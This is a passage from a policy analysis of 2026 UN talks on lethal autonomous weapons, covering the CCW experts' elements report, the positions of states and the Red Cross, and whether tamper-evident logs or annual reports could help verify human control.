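Logs could make such a claim easier to check. Fujimoto and Benz list logs among the things states might agree to share for inspection, along with code, training data and the numerical settings of a trained model. States would not have to open their logs in advance if the logs were tamper-evident, meaning others could detect any later change. Software can calculate a short code, called a hash, from any record, and changing a single character of the record changes the hash. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it. A could send its latest hash to B or to a neutral body every evening without revealing the entries. After an incident, A would open the entries for that attack and supply only the hashes for the rest. B could then recalculate the chain and confirm that nobody had rewritten those entries since the evening A sent the hash.

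Opening the log would reveal more about human control than any of the other measures, because the entries could include the weapon's mode, the evidence on the screen and how long the officer took. It would not prove that the entries were true when the software wrote them, or that the log included every attack. A might refuse to open the log, but the refusal would be public, and A could no longer successfully rewrite the record after a disaster.

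Fujimoto and Benz cite work arguing that openness may cause instability by exposing weaknesses that a rival can exploit. They also cite one author who thinks that arms control can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. The first objection is serious when states share source code or target libraries, but much weaker when they share a log entry about a strike that both sides already know about.

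### What the experts agreed in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, has 128 parties. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts were to write the content of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. They met for 30 days over three years. On the last evening, 4 September 2026, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", and the group adopted its report overnight. The text is not binding (Reuters, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

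The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and attack a target without human intervention, as quoted in translation by InfoCom, a Greek news site. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair said before the adoption that "What matters is what a system is capable of doing", whatever its designers meant it for. The description excludes a weapon that attacks a specific group of targets chosen by the people planning the attack, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system picks targets within it, the description applies.

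This approach helps outside monitors because they can establish what a drone can do more easily than how soldiers used it. A drone with both modes would meet the description even if a soldier always kept it in manual mode. But states may not all read the text this way. Türkiye stressed that the paragraph is only descriptive and does not restrict what states may agree later. EJIL: Talk!'s legal analysis *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

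The report also requires human involvement in the use of these weapons. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair says the elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specify how people exercise them. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it sets no new legal standard and does not demand constant direct control. Türkiye also reads the text as allowing a weapon to act on its own within mission limits that a person authorised beforehand. Under that reading, a loitering munition could be allowed to search for six hours if an officer had approved the area and the type of target.

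The word order may matter. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September both the chair and the Turkish delegate spoke of control and human judgment. A government could argue from that order that only the judgment has to be human. The September transcripts are unofficial, so anyone who relies on this difference should check it against the official report, which the UN disarmament office lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

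Other changes are clearer. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, and narrowed its scope from all international law to the law of war. The final version also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability would have been the most useful of these to a monitor, because investigators cannot trace an attack to a decision without records. Dropping the reference to design and development matters too, because engineers can reduce an operator's control long before she sees a target.

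The day before the adoption, the chair had already removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters, according to another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A similar paragraph in the December draft had told states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. It made an exception for a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, which states would later destroy. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Stocks and their destruction were among the few things in the draft that inspectors could have counted.

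He also changed a requirement about understanding, because understanding is "difficult to ensure". The text now requires that people *can* understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. An army could meet this requirement by providing a good manual, even if its operators never read it.

### Where the main states and the Red Cross stand

The United States does not accept human control as a separate legal requirement. In 2025 its delegation called "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a new term that the law of war does not require, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It argued that states understand such phrases differently and that the group should explain existing law in detail and list specific measures. The criticism is fair, and specific measures would be easier to monitor than a general phrase. But in September 2026 the United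 States sought more flexibility in the parts of the text on human judgment, Reuters reported. Human Rights Watch names the United States and Russia among the states that weakened the text, but does not say who asked for each cut.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm. It repeated its position that new restrictions are unnecessary and that each state should choose the "specific forms and methods" of human control. Under that rule, there would be no common standard for B to accuse A of breaking. China welcomed the report, supported the further development of rules, and asked for a next step that everyone could accept.

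Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 countries were ready, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining issues. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted states to negotiate a new protocol within one year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

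The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants a treaty, but thinks the elements are missing two rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the final cuts, called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The first rule would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not risk killing civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The second would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be taking civilians home by the time the weapon strikes.

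These two rules would be easier to verify than a rule on human control because they concern the weapon itself, which sometimes survives for others to examine. Investigators who recover a drone's software may be able to tell whether it can recognise people, even if they cannot tell what its operator knew. But the rules would not solve the problem of updates, and a state could still claim that an operator had chosen a human target.

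### The resolution and the Review Conference

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots reports the vote in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and the Red Cross describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The vote shows how widely governments want rules, but such resolutions do not bind states. The General Assembly can decide by majority, whereas the parties to the convention in Geneva need consensus, so one government can block an agreement there despite this wide support.

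This became clear in November at the parties' Review Conference, held every five years. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

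The resulting mandate gives an expert group two years, until 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiations immediately. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down.

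Both reactions are reasonable. The mandate keeps the United States and Russia in the talks, and an agreement without them would leave out two of the states whose competition matters most. But the mandate also lets either of them block any provision on verification. Supporters of a treaty could move the work to the General Assembly and write stronger rules there, but those rules would bind only the states that joined the treaty.

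### Whether any of these texts provides for monitoring

The chair's summary of the elements covers a description of the weapons, the law that applies, control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility. It mentions no inspections, data exchange or body that would check whether states comply. The elements refer to legal reviews of weapons, but Türkiye said that each state conducts these under its own obligations and that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data.

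The Red Cross's proposed additions set rules for targets but not for checking compliance. The accounts of the November mandate mention an instrument and its legal status, but no monitoring. States therefore remain free to decide for themselves whether their officers have enough control and to keep the evidence secret.

The new group could begin with modest duties that have a precedent in the convention. The convention's amended protocol on landmines requires member states to report annually on how they carry it out. A similar report on autonomous weapons could list policy changes, the number of weapons per operator and the past year's incidents. It would depend on governments answering honestly, but it would give rivals and researchers a dated baseline from each one.

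Even reports achieve little if nobody discusses them. Nakamitsu said that procedural disputes had prevented the November conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. A state that wants monitoring in the new instrument has until 2028 to propose it, and any of the other 127 parties can block the proposal.
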